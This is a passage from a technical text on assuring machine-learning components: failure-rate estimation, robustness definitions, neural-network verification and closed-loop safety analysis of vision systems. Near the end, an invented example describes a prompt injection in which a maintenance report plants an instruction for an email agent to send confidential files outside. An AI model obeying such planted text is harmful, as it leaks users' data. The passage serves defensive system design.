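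The belief in perfection is hard to justify for learned models, since Bensalem and colleagues doubt that any real one is free of faults. An assessor can make a weaker claim, for example a 90 percent probability that the failure rate is at most a tenth of the limit. This raises the number of operations for the sign component only slightly, to about 4,150. But the assessor still needs grounds for the 90 percent. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) consider such prior knowledge hard to gather for learned models. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, they propose a method of estimating a classifier's failure rate that could help to supply it.

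### Estimating errors cell by cell

The method starts by dividing the space of possible inputs into $m$ small cells. For each cell $i$, engineers estimate the probability $\mathrm{Op}_i$ that an input in operation falls into it and the probability $\lambda_i$ that the model misclassifies such an input. The overall probability of misclassification is the sum of the products:

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\, \lambda_i$$

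The method estimates how often each cell occurs by fitting a smooth density to the collected data. It estimates the error rate within a cell by drawing random inputs from the cell and comparing the model's answers with the cell's true label. This checks the model on many slight variations of the collected inputs, not only on the inputs themselves as ordinary testing does.

Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions:

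1. Inputs of different classes are always some minimum distance apart, and engineers can estimate this distance from existing data.
2. The dataset follows the operational profile.
3. All inputs in a sufficiently small cell have the same true label.
4. In every cell, the model does better than random guessing.
5. Inputs are uniformly distributed within each cell.
6. The unknown frequencies and error rates of the cells are independent of each other.
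7. For high-dimensional inputs, the uncertainty comes mainly from examining only a sample of cells, so errors in the estimated frequencies and error rates are negligible.

They first tried the method on points in a square, where they could examine every cell. One dataset came from a Siemens Mobility challenge, and the other two were synthetic.

| Dataset | Cells | Test error | Mean cell error, equal weights | Mean cell error, weighted by frequency |
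| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siemens challenge | 62,500 | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse synthetic data | 62,500 | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Dense synthetic data | 250,000 | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |

In the Siemens dataset, weighting by frequency raises the estimate by almost two thirds because the model errs most near the middle of the square, where inputs are also most common.

The gap between the test error and the weighted estimate is harder to accept. If the test data follow the operational profile, both columns estimate the same probability, yet they differ almost fourfold for the Siemens data and almost tenfold for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues take the low cell errors as a sign that the model is robust, but at least part of the gap may come from cells that contain no data. The method takes the majority vote of the model's own predictions as the true label for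 such a cell, so if the model is wrong throughout the cell, the method records no error. Dong and colleagues concede that the fourth assumption is strong if the model performs very badly in some regions.

The confidence bounds also look too tight. For the Siemens data, the published upper bound is 0.004899, barely above the estimate of 0.004891. The published formula gives that bound only if the figures listed as variances are standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound should be about 0.0088.

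Camera images require further compromises, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixel values. In one case study, each image from an underwater vehicle had 196,608 values, which Dong and colleagues compressed to eight with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct images from a short summary. They estimated frequencies in the compressed space, converted points back into images and examined the model only around a random sample of them. The seventh assumption applies here and removes two sources of uncertainty from the result.

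Dong and colleagues tested the underwater vehicle only in a simulator, where it had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and a docking cage. They compared an ordinary detector with one given adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. Adversarial training lowered the mean average precision, a summary score for detection, from 0.917 to 0.854 on test images, but also lowered the estimated probability of misclassification.

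A second study used a physical ground robot that recognised five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced the same score from 0.988 to 0.801, and for the one-way sign from 0.990 to 0.520. Dong and colleagues warn that the loss of accuracy may outweigh the gain in robustness and make the detector less reliable. The two studies suggest that engineers cannot rank models by reliability from a test score alone. Both cover only classification, not whether the detector locates an object correctly, detects it in time and keeps track of it.

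The method also does not remove the need for a large sample of real operations. Suppose some condition, such as a freshly repainted sign, occurs in one taxi operation in 5,000 and always causes a failure, which uses up the entire budget of $2 \times 10^{-4}$. A dataset of 1,000 approaches would have an 82 percent chance of containing no example of it, and the estimated frequency of its cells would then depend on how the density model extrapolates. To have a 95 percent chance of recording it, engineers need about 15,000 approaches, the same number as under the 3/p rule.

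### Sorting evidence by situation

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (August 2026) proposed dividing the operational design domain more coarsely, into situations that engineers can understand more easily, such as rain at night or clear weather by day. They record successes and failures separately for each situation, then weight the records by how often the situations occur to get an overall estimate.

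For a situation with $r$ successes and $s$ failures, the expected success rate and the uncertainty are

$$E = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

under a neutral prior. The uncertainty equals 1 before any observations and shrinks as they accumulate. If it is unclear which situation the system was in, CUBICS splits the observation. For example, a failure that occurred with 80 percent probability in rain and 20 percent in dry weather adds 0.8 failures to one record and 0.2 to the other.

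In a simulation of 5,000 operating cycles with eight situations, the estimates converged towards the true failure rates. Herd and colleagues then applied the method to a YOLOv12 object detector that they had trained on BDD100K, a public dataset of 100,000 driving images. They used the 10,000 validation images as evidence. The results for people were as follows.

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
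| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled figure does not show how badly the detector did in fog at dawn or dusk. Herd and colleagues combined the separate records and got the same overall detection rate as by pooling, but with 21 times the uncertainty. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the uncertainty was 15 to 25 times as high.

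The prior mattered only where data were scarce. As the prior success rate went from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimate for clear days stayed at 0.650, while the estimate for fog rose from 0.217 to 0.283. The apparent detection rate in fog also rose visibly when Herd and colleagues mislabelled even a small share of clear-day results as fog.

They acknowledge several limits. The number of situations multiplies with every added factor, so a realistic design domain would leave many records almost empty. Within a situation, the method treats all detections as interchangeable, although failures may cluster, for instance around people in dark clothing at night. The method also omits situations that nobody thought of. The study covers a single component that misses about a third of the people in the images, so it demonstrates a way of organising evidence but is far from demonstrating a rate such as $2 \times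 10^{-4}$.

Sorting by situation barely reduces the total amount of testing, but it shows whether evidence from one fleet applies to another, which the pooled record does not. Suppose the passenger fleet in the earlier example completes 15,000 approaches without a failure. Only about 750 of them took place at night, enough to support a night failure rate below 0.004. The cargo fleet does 60 percent of its taxiing at night, so a night failure rate of 0.004 would produce 0.0024 failures per operation, twelve times the budget. The cargo operator would need about 9,000 failure-free approaches at night.

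### Learning the profile in use

All these methods depend on the operational profile, which nobody has observed before the system enters service. Training data are a poor substitute because, as Dong and colleagues point out, developers usually balance them across categories so that the model does well in all of them. They suggest starting from records of similar products, adjusted by experts, and then using unlabelled images to update the profile during operation, with a statistical alarm for sudden changes.

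Herd and colleagues also propose learning from operation by running the component in shadow mode, where it processes live data but has no influence on the system. Developers can then record its failures without endangering anyone.

This works well for common conditions. After about 300 taxi operations, an airline could tell whether 5 percent or 11 percent of its operations take place at night. Failure rates take far longer to learn, because engineers need thousands of operations and the right answer for each one. An airport chart could show where the signs are for the sign detector, but a car in shadow mode has no such chart of pedestrians. The car's human driver also determines what the camera records, so the profile may change once the component begins to brake or steer.

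For the sign alert, monitoring in use could therefore supply both the profile and the failure rate within months, while the pilot's lookout remains the main safeguard. For a required rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, shadow mode makes it safe to collect data but does not reduce the three billion hours needed. Monitoring also has to keep up with change, but CUBICS gives old and new observations equal weight, so if a detector has recently become worse, its record can stay good for a long time.

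### After retraining

Monitoring will eventually uncover failures, and developers will want to retrain the network to correct them. The retrained network is a different function, so a clean record for the old version does not establish the failure rate of the new one.

Conventional software raises the same problem whenever programmers fix a fault. Reliability growth models address it by extrapolating from the failure rates of successive versions. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six experimental programs. In the first, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed faults. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be removed to meet their mission requirement would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

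Such extrapolation is even less reliable for learned models. A programmer who corrects one line usually leaves most of the program unchanged, but retraining can alter every parameter of a network. The new version may recognise the signs that the old one missed but fail on others that the old one recognised. CUBICS assumes a fixed failure rate within each situation, so adding results from the new version to the old record would mix two different rates.

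Some of the evidence still applies to the new network. The operational profile describes the world outside the network, so it remains valid as long as the aircraft's use stays the same. The recorded approaches and their labels also remain valid, and engineers can quickly run the new network on all 15,000. This works for the sign alert because its output does not affect what the camera records before the alert. For a component that steers, a recording cannot show what would have happened after a different decision.

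The recordings lose their value as a test if developers use them for training or for choosing between versions. Suppose a team produces 20 versions that all fail at exactly the permitted rate, and tests each on 15,000 approaches. Each version has a 5 percent chance of passing with no failures. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 64 percent, although none is better than the others. A team that retrains often therefore needs a steady supply of new recordings, or a final set that it uses only once.

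## Robustness as a safety measure and as a security measure

A failure rate weights each error by how often it occurs in use, so an error that only an attacker would trigger barely affects it. Engineers therefore also measure a model's robustness, meaning how reliably its answers stay correct when the input changes slightly. Adversarial robustness depends on whether any allowed change makes the model err, and probabilistic robustness depends on how likely a random change is to cause an error. A model can fail completely on adversarial robustness and still score almost perfectly on probabilistic robustness.

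### Two definitions of robustness

Both definitions start from a set of allowed changes. Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer for image $x$, and let $B(x,\gamma)$ be the set of all images $x'$ within distance $\gamma$ of $x$. Researchers often measure distance as the largest change in any single pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets every pixel become up to eight levels lighter or darker.

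Adversarial robustness requires the same answer throughout the set:

$$\mathrm{AR}(x,\gamma) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x') = f(x) \text{ for every } x' \in B(x,\gamma) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a randomly drawn change leaves the answer as it was. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines it as an expected value:

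$$\mathrm{PR}(x,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \Pr(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(x') = f(x)]\big]$$

Here $\Pr(\cdot \mid x)$ is the distribution of changes within the allowed set. Engineers have to choose this distribution, for instance to match a camera's noise, and a different choice can give the same model a different score.

Suppose there are a million allowed changes to an image, all equally likely, and the model errs on one of them. Its adversarial robustness for that image is 0, and its probabilistic robustness is 0.999999.

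If each of the twelve images received a random change, the sign detector would make a single error of this kind in about one approach in 83,000. The component would still confirm the sign, because it fails to confirm a sign only after seven misses.

An attacker can search for the harmful change instead of waiting for it to occur by chance. A program that tried 1,000 random changes a second would find it in about 17 minutes on average, and a search guided by the model's parameters is usually much faster. Because the network is deterministic, the change works every time the attacker reproduces it exactly. An attacker who has stolen a copy of the detector's parameters can run this search in private.

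Zhao links adversarial robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety. He considers worst-case tests often unnecessary when there is no attacker, because it is enough to keep the risk of an error below an acceptable threshold.

Both definitions compare the model's answer for the changed image with its answer for the original, without checking whether either answer is right. A network that never reported a sign would score 1 on both definitions. Dong and colleagues therefore use "astuteness", which requires the answer to match the true label.

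### From one image to all images

To describe a whole model, engineers average over images. The average of the probabilistic measure, which Zhao calls total statistical robustness, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\big[\mathrm{PR}(X,\gamma)\big]$$

where $D$ is the distribution of inputs. If $D$ is the operational profile and correctness replaces consistency, this is again a failure rate of the kind that safety engineers need. The usual average for adversarial robustness is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change.

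The two averages can rank models in opposite order. In an invented example, model A errs on one in a million changes to each image. Model B makes no errors on 99 percent of images but errs on half of all changes to the rest.

| Model | Robust accuracy | Average probabilistic robustness | Errors per million random changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0% | 0.999999 | 1 |
| B | 99% | 0.995 | 5,000 |

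Model A is far better against changes that arise by chance, while an attacker who must use whatever image comes along would have far less success against model B. But an attacker who can choose which sign to tamper with, and when, will look for an image on which model B is weak. Averaging over images assumes that they are selected by chance, which is a safety assumption even when robustness on each image is measured in the worst case. Dong and colleagues report the related objection that such averages are often misleading, because a model is perfectly robust only if it withstands every change to every input, which is very rarely achievable.

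Probabilistic robustness can be slow to measure. By the 3/p rule, testers need about three million random changes to an image, none causing an error, to support a score of 0.999999. At 1,000 changes a second, that takes 50 minutes for one image and about two and a half years for all 26,393 images in Pai's test set. Some estimators reduce the work by breaking a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If an error requires six steps, each with a conditional probability of one in ten, testers can estimate each step from a modest sample and multiply the results.

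Zhao lists fifteen papers on such estimators since 2019, nearly all on image classification, and finds no common benchmark for them. Models are therefore harder to compare on the measure that better suits safety than on adversarial robustness, for which public rankings exist.

### The argument from a score to a security requirement

Suppose the security requirement for the sign alert is that nobody within the threat model can silence it. A developer who wants to judge the alert by the network's robust accuracy relies on three premises:

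1. The allowed changes in the test match what the attacker can do.
2. The attack in the test is as strong as a real one.
3. An error by the model harms the system.

A good robustness score is evidence of security only if the test allows enough changes and uses a strong enough attack. A bad score is not evidence of insecurity if the system tolerates the model's errors.

### Whether the allowed changes match the threat model

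The threat model has to be defined before the test because it determines which changes to allow. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, by Smith, Martinez and colleagues, describes an assessment method from Sandia National Laboratories in the US that follows this order. The assessors agree on the goal, scope and threat model, then look for every point where someone could affect the model.

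Besides altering inputs, an attacker may poison the training data, extract the model through repeated queries, replace the stored model file or edit a configuration setting. Improving the network's adversarial robustness would not protect against an attacker who raises the sign detector's voting threshold from six detections to twelve. With a miss rate of 0.1 and independent misses, the detector would then overlook about 72 percent of signs.

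Even for altered inputs, the usual tests cover only part of what an attacker can do. A black sticker on the white bar of a No Entry sign changes few pixels, but may change them by 200 levels, far more than the eight that a common test allows. The same test allows changes that a person with a sticker could not make, such as adjusting thousands of pixels separately by a few levels each.

*RobustBench: a standardized adversarial robustness benchmark* illustrates how much a robustness score depends on the set of allowed changes to the input. It ranks image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes. In late 2020, the best entry kept an accuracy of 65.87 percent when every pixel could change by up to eight levels. When the limit was instead on the combined size of all the pixel changes, the best entry kept 80.53 percent. An ordinary network fell from 94.78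 percent on unaltered images to 0.00 percent under both limits.

The changes allowed in a robustness test can be far smaller than realistic ones. An annual competition tests verifiers, which are programs that try either to prove that a network has a property for every input in a stated region or to find a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe one set of tasks in which a camera shifts by around a hundredth of a millimetre. The camera on a taxiing aircraft moves 1.6 metres between images, about 160,000 times as far.

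Another set of tasks uses traffic signs and allows pixel changes of 1 to 15 levels. A passing shadow can darken a sign by more than that. One network in this set correctly classifies 96.45 percent of German signs but only 81.50 percent of Chinese signs from the classes both countries share. A proof that its classification of a German sign stays the same under pixel changes of 15 levels would give no assurance about a Chinese sign.

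An attacker with a paintbrush also lacks the precise control that adversarial robustness assumes. The attacker chooses the pattern on the sign, but not the light, distance or angle at which the camera sees it. A suitable measure would combine a search over patterns with a probability over views:

$$\max_{a \in A}\; \Pr_{v}\big(f \text{ misses the sign with pattern } a \text{ in view } v\big)$$

where $A$ is the set of patterns the attacker can apply and $v$ is a random view. The single harmful change in a million is of little use to this attacker, because a slight difference in the light would probably turn it into one of the harmless changes. Someone who can alter the images between the camera and the network could use it every time. The same flaw in the network can therefore break a security requirement under one threat model and be irrelevant under another.

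### Whether the test attack is strong enough

To calculate robust accuracy exactly, testers would have to examine every allowed change. In practice they attack the model and count the images on which the attack fails. The result is an upper limit on the true value, since a stronger attack might succeed on more images.

RobustBench applies the same fixed group of attacks to every model. Its late-2020 ranking included four defences published in 2019 and 2020 that kept less than 2 percent accuracy under attack, one of them 0.00 percent. The best entries did much better. Where their developers had found a lower figure with their own attacks, it was at most 0.06 percentage points below RobustBench's.

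An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. RobustBench treats adaptive attacks as valuable but does not make them its standard, because they take a lot of time and cannot be standardised. Instead, it restricts the kinds of model it accepts so that standard attacks give a reasonable estimate of robustness. This is sensible for comparing research models, but a real attacker can study whatever defence the system has. Over time, a fixed model's measured robustness can only fall, because each new attack may succeed where earlier ones failed.

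Progress on the ranking has been slow. The National Academies put the best robust accuracy at not much more than 70 percent, only a few points above the leading result of late 2020. Even if this figure were exact, the model would still misclassify nearly three in ten images under attack. The test uses only small photographs and limits changes to eight levels per pixel.

The 2026 verification competition provides evidence of how much the search method matters. One set of tasks concerns ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The three leading verifiers found that 47 of the 186 properties they checked were false. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for counterexamples with a standard attack, found 38 of the 47, so a developer who relied on it would have missed almost a fifth of the violations.

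The difference was larger on 200 image tasks from CIFAR-100, a collection with a hundred classes. SuperSimple's attack found counterexamples for 33 images. NNV, whose search tries a fixed number of simulated inputs, found them for only 12. With NNV's search alone, 94 percent of the images would have appeared secure, compared with 83.5 percent after the stronger search. (The team that proposed these tasks had removed images that were easy to prove robust, so neither figure describes the networks in general.)

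Standard attacks miss some counterexamples. The competition includes tasks in which the designers hid counterexamples where such attacks have difficulty finding them, to catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof. These tasks are artificial, but they show that a failed attack does not prove that no counterexample exists.

### Proofs of robustness

A robustness proof covers every allowed change to the input, including those no attacker has thought of, so it holds no matter how strong attacks are now or become later. Verifiers commonly calculate bounds on the network's outputs over the whole allowed set. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the network is robust, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, which can take a very long time.

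*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools, and the 2026 competition had thirteen. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track tasks (94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Another tool, SuperSimple, settled 46 percent.

The share of settled tasks overstates what developers can prove about useful networks. For one set of tasks, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with current methods for making networks provably robust, then ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The last column in the following table gives the range in which the true robust accuracy must lie. The lower bound counts only the images proven robust, and the upper bound adds the undecided ones.

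| Images and allowed change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proven robust | Undecided | Range for robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.0–72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.5–36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.6–35.9% |
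| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.8–30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.4–32.4% |

The ranges overlap in all three pairs, so these results don't show which network in each pair is more robust. Under the smallest change to CIFAR-10 images, the wide network has fewer proofs but might still be more robust. The undecided images alone took about 35 days of computing time.

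When an attacker can change each pixel by up to eight levels, developers can prove robustness for about 35 percent of images, while the best models tested by attack still classify around 70 percent correctly. The gap indicates what a developer currently gives up by insisting on proof. It does not measure how many attacks remain undiscovered, because the figures come from different networks. All these figures are far below the 90 percent of signs that Pai's detector has to find in ordinary images.

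The National Academies observe that formal methods do not scale to large, deep networks, so verification has to rely on testing. The competition has since kept adding tasks, and one of its networks has 138 million parameters. But to make an object detector manageable, the designers had to replace most of it with a much smaller network and shrink the images to 52 by 52 pixels.

A verifier can also be wrong. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such failure, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Vibecheck, the runner-up, had none, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to require verifiers to supply proofs of their positive results, so that users no longer have to trust the tool.

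Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and different hardware or software may round differently. The organisers check counterexamples on one fixed software version and acknowledge that this cannot settle borderline cases for other versions. To use a proof for an aircraft, engineers would have to make sure that it also holds for the onboard computer.

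### Whether a model error harms the system

The usual score for an attack on a network is the share of images on which it succeeds. For the sign alert, the binomial formula converts this share into the proportion of approaches on which the component fails to confirm the sign.

| Images missed | Approaches without a confirmed sign |
| --- | --- |
| 10% (permitted miss rate) | 0.005% |
| 30% | 3.9% |
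| 50% | 39% |
| 70% | 88% |
| 90% | 99.95% |

An attack that triples the miss rate to 30 percent leaves the alert working on 96 of 100 approaches, and one that raises it to 90 percent disables the alert almost completely. These figures assume that misses are independent, which is even less plausible for a painted sign than for an ordinary one. If the pattern works either for a whole approach or not at all, a 30 percent success rate prevents the alert on 30 percent of approaches.

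The distance at which the attack works can matter more than how often it works. The component has to confirm the sign while the aircraft is between about 85 and 66 metres away. Suppose an attack succeeds on every image taken within 60 metres and on none from farther away. At a constant speed, the network misses the sign in 71 percent of the images taken from 85 metres onward, but the alert has already sounded by the time the attack starts to work. Another attack might succeed only between 85 and 66 metres. It affects 22 percent of the images, but every alert comes too late for the aircraft to stop. Ranking the attacks by share of images would therefore make the harmless one look more than three times as effective as the dangerous one.

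The pilot's lookout is another layer of protection, and a pattern that people can barely see does not affect it. An attacker who threw a sheet over the sign would defeat both the pilot and the detector. This attack needs no knowledge of neural networks, and a robustness test does not cover it.

Testers therefore have to trace the consequences of an attack. In Smith and colleagues' method, testers record what a successful attack does to the model and to the parts of the system that use its output, then assess how severely the attack affects the purpose of the whole system. For the sign alert, they would count the aircraft that pass a No Entry sign as well as the images that the network gets wrong.

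For small control systems, verifiers can examine the consequences directly. One set of tasks in the 2026 competition combines a learned safety certificate, the controller and a model of the system's motion into a single network. The verifier must prove that the system stays within its safety limits from every state that the certificate classes as safe. Three tools settled all twelve tasks, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The systems have only two to six state variables, such as position and speed, whereas even a small camera image has thousands of pixel values.

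A related set of tasks, based on an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, avoids this difficulty by replacing the camera with a second network. This network generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, so the verifier has to consider only four inputs. The proof covers only images that the second network can produce, so it does not cover a sticker that the network never learned to generate.

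### Protecting a system whose model can be fooled

A system can meet a security requirement that its model does not. In an invented example, a software agent uses a language model to read documents and operate tools such as email. An airline employee asks it to summarise the day's maintenance reports and send the summary to the station manager. One report contains a planted instruction to send confidential files to an outside address. The security requirement is that nothing written in a report can make the agent send data to an address the employee did not choose.

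Suppose the model ignores 98 percent of planted instructions. That rate might be acceptable for chance disturbances, but an attacker can plant an instruction in one report after another. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 87 percent. Better training might raise the rate to 99.9 percent, which would reduce that chance to about 10 percent.

The developers can instead limit what the text of a report can affect. Ordinary software uses the employee's request to fix the steps and the recipient before the model reads any report. The software then passes the reports to a model that can write a summary but cannot use any tools, and sends the result to the station manager. This model may follow a planted instruction every time, but it cannot send an email elsewhere. The requirement holds however robust the model is, provided that the software is correct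 and the attacker cannot alter the request. Reviewers can check the software line by line, which they cannot do with the model.

The protection covers only the stated requirement. A planted sentence can still make the summary false, for example by causing it to omit a defective brake. If the station manager acts on that summary, the attacker has caused a hazard without sending any file to the wrong address. The developers would need a separate requirement for the summary's accuracy, and the model's robustness would matter again.

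The restriction also makes the agent less useful. The agent cannot follow a request such as "send each report to the engineer it names", because the recipients depend on text that an attacker may have written. The developers could have the employee confirm each address, or allow only addresses from the company's directory. Confirmation takes time, and people may approve requests without reading them. An attacker could still redirect a report to the wrong colleague if the agent is limited to the directory. How much usefulness to give up depends on the harm a wrong email could cause, which the model's robustness score does not measure.

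## Safety and risk as properties of the whole system

A model's error rate leaves out harm in the same way, because it counts every mistake equally. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for arguing that a learned component is acceptably safe. It notes that engineers generally cannot measure risk on a model, so they have to translate the safety requirement into something they can measure, such as the number of correct detections in a test set. In its example, misreading a 40 mph speed sign as 30 mph affects safety less than misreading it as 70 mph.

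### Errors of unequal harm

Suppose, with invented figures, that two models each read 10,000 signs with a limit of 40 mph.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signs misread | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong reading | 30 mph | 70 mph |
| Harm per misreading | 1 | 50 |
| Total harm | 100 | 1,000 |

Model B makes a fifth as many errors as model A but poses ten times the risk. It would still be riskier than model A as long as a reading of 70 did more than five times as much harm as a reading of 30.

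The harm per misreading depends on the rest of the car. Suppose the car also has a map of speed limits and obeys the lower of the two values. Misreading a sign as 70 then causes harm only where the map is also wrong, and the average harm might fall from 50 to 1. Model B's total drops to 20, while model A's stays at 100 because the car still slows to 30. Model A's risk is now five times model B's, although neither model has changed.

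In general, the risk is

$$R = \sum_{s} \Pr(s) \sum_{y} \Pr(y \mid s)\; h(s,y)$$

where $s$ is the true situation, $y$ is the model's answer and $h(s,y)$ is the harm that follows from that answer in that situation. The operational profile supplies the first factor. Developers estimate the second from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true class. The harm comes from the design of the system and its surroundings. For a cancer screening system, Hawkins and colleagues note, it matters how closely an independent clinician scrutinises the output.

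The formula assigns a fixed harm to each error, which works for a single sign or X-ray. It works less well when the system acts on a stream of answers, because the effect of an error then depends on the answers before and after it and on how the software uses them.

Suppose a car's detector always locates a person on a scooter correctly but labels them sometimes as a pedestrian and sometimes as a cyclist. The car's tracking software needs ten successive positions to predict where the person is going, and it discards the earlier positions whenever the label changes. If the label changes between consecutive images 20 percent of the time, the software has ten usable positions only 13 percent of the time ($0.8^9$). The rest of the time, the car detects the person but cannot predict that they are about to cross its path.

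Better classification would help. If the label changed only 5 percent of the time, the software could predict the path 63 percent of the time. But if the tracking software kept the positions when the label changed, it could always predict the path after the first ten images, even with the original detector. A test of the detector alone would show some confusion between two similar classes but would not reveal the danger.

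### Weighting errors by their effect on the planner

One way to bring the system into the measurement is to weight each perception error by its effect on the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed. Engineers run the planner twice, once on the real scene $s$ and once on the scene as the model perceived it, $\hat{s}$. They then compare the two resulting actions in the real scene:

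$$\Delta = C\big(a(\hat{s}),\, s\big) - C\big(a(s),\, s\big)$$

Here $a$ is the action that the planner chooses and $C$ is the cost of that action, such as the risk of a collision. $\Delta$ is large if the model misses a pedestrian in the car's path, but probably zero if it misses one walking away on the far pavement. Some misclassifications are also harmless. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) describes a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance.

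A weighted score of this kind describes a model together with one planner. A new planner can make a previously harmless error dangerous, so engineers have to recalculate the score whenever the planner changes. A poor planner can also make a poor model look good. If the planner ignores pedestrians near the kerb even when the model detects them, the score does not penalise the model for missing them. The score also treats each moment separately, so it would not reflect the discarded positions in the scooter example unless the engineers ran the tracking software over whole sequences.

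### Modelling the control loop

Errors accumulate when a system's actions determine what its camera captures next. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studied this in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing. A controller uses these estimates to steer, and the camera takes the next image from the aircraft's new position.

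The network and the camera are too complicated to analyse directly, so Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced both with a table of probabilities. They divided the aircraft's position into five classes and its heading into three, then counted TaxiNet's outputs on 11,108 labelled images. TaxiNet classified the position correctly in 62 percent of the images and the heading in 70 percent. They combined these counts with simple models of the controller and the aircraft in a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. A standard program can calculate from this the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees away from the taxiway's direction.

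The first two steps show how the loop turns classification errors into a hazard. The two-step figures are new calculations from the published probabilities and control rules. An aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. TaxiNet misclassifies its heading as left in 30 percent of such images, and the controller then usually steers right. When position errors are also included, the aircraft has a 27 percent probability of turning right and a 12 percent probability of turning left, although it should go straight.

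Most wrong turns are recoverable. In the model, a turn is excessive when an aircraft that already points right turns further right. After a wrong turn to the right, the probability of this is 3.7 percent, mainly from cases where TaxiNet classifies the aircraft as on the centreline and pointing left. The probability of an excessive turn within two steps is therefore about 1 percent. Nearly all of it comes from turns to the right, because TaxiNet misclassified right as left in 10.7 percent of images and never misclassified left as right. The 70 percent accuracy figure does not show this imbalance.

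Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that checks the network's internal activity for patterns associated with errors. About 82 percent of the images passed. When an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops after a set number of consecutive failures. Among the images that passed, heading accuracy was 76 percent, an improvement of only six percentage points. But the share of right headings mistaken for left fell from 10.7 to 4.8 percent. By the same two-step calculation, the probability of an excessive turn falls by more than half, to about 0.4 percent.

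The Markov chain treats repeated checks as independent, so three failures in a row have a probability of 0.6 percent. As with Pai's voting rule, this assumption is too optimistic if failures persist from one image to the next. In that case, the aircraft will stop more often than the model predicts.

Rare confusions are another weak point. TaxiNet never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, but by the 3/p rule the true rate could be as high as 0.14 percent. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for such uncertainty, but they left out transitions that never appeared in the data. The calculation also exceeded its two-hour limit beyond four steps.

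They also assumed that the distribution of images stays fixed. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the same kind of data into bright and dark images and found that TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25 percent in bright light and 53.87 percent in the dark. They built a separate table of probabilities for each condition and calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline over two periods of 20 steps. The figures below are the worst case when the aircraft has at least a 0.9 probability of starting on the line and pointing straight.

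| Light in the first and second period | Probability of straying too far |
| --- | --- |
| Bright, bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled data in both periods | 0.307 |

In the dark, TaxiNet makes about five times as many heading errors as in bright light, and the aircraft is 18 times as likely to stray. Pooling the two conditions gives a probability of straying that is ten times too high for bright light and little more than half the true figure for the dark. Pooling in effect assumes that the light changes at random from one step to the next, but real darkness persists across steps.

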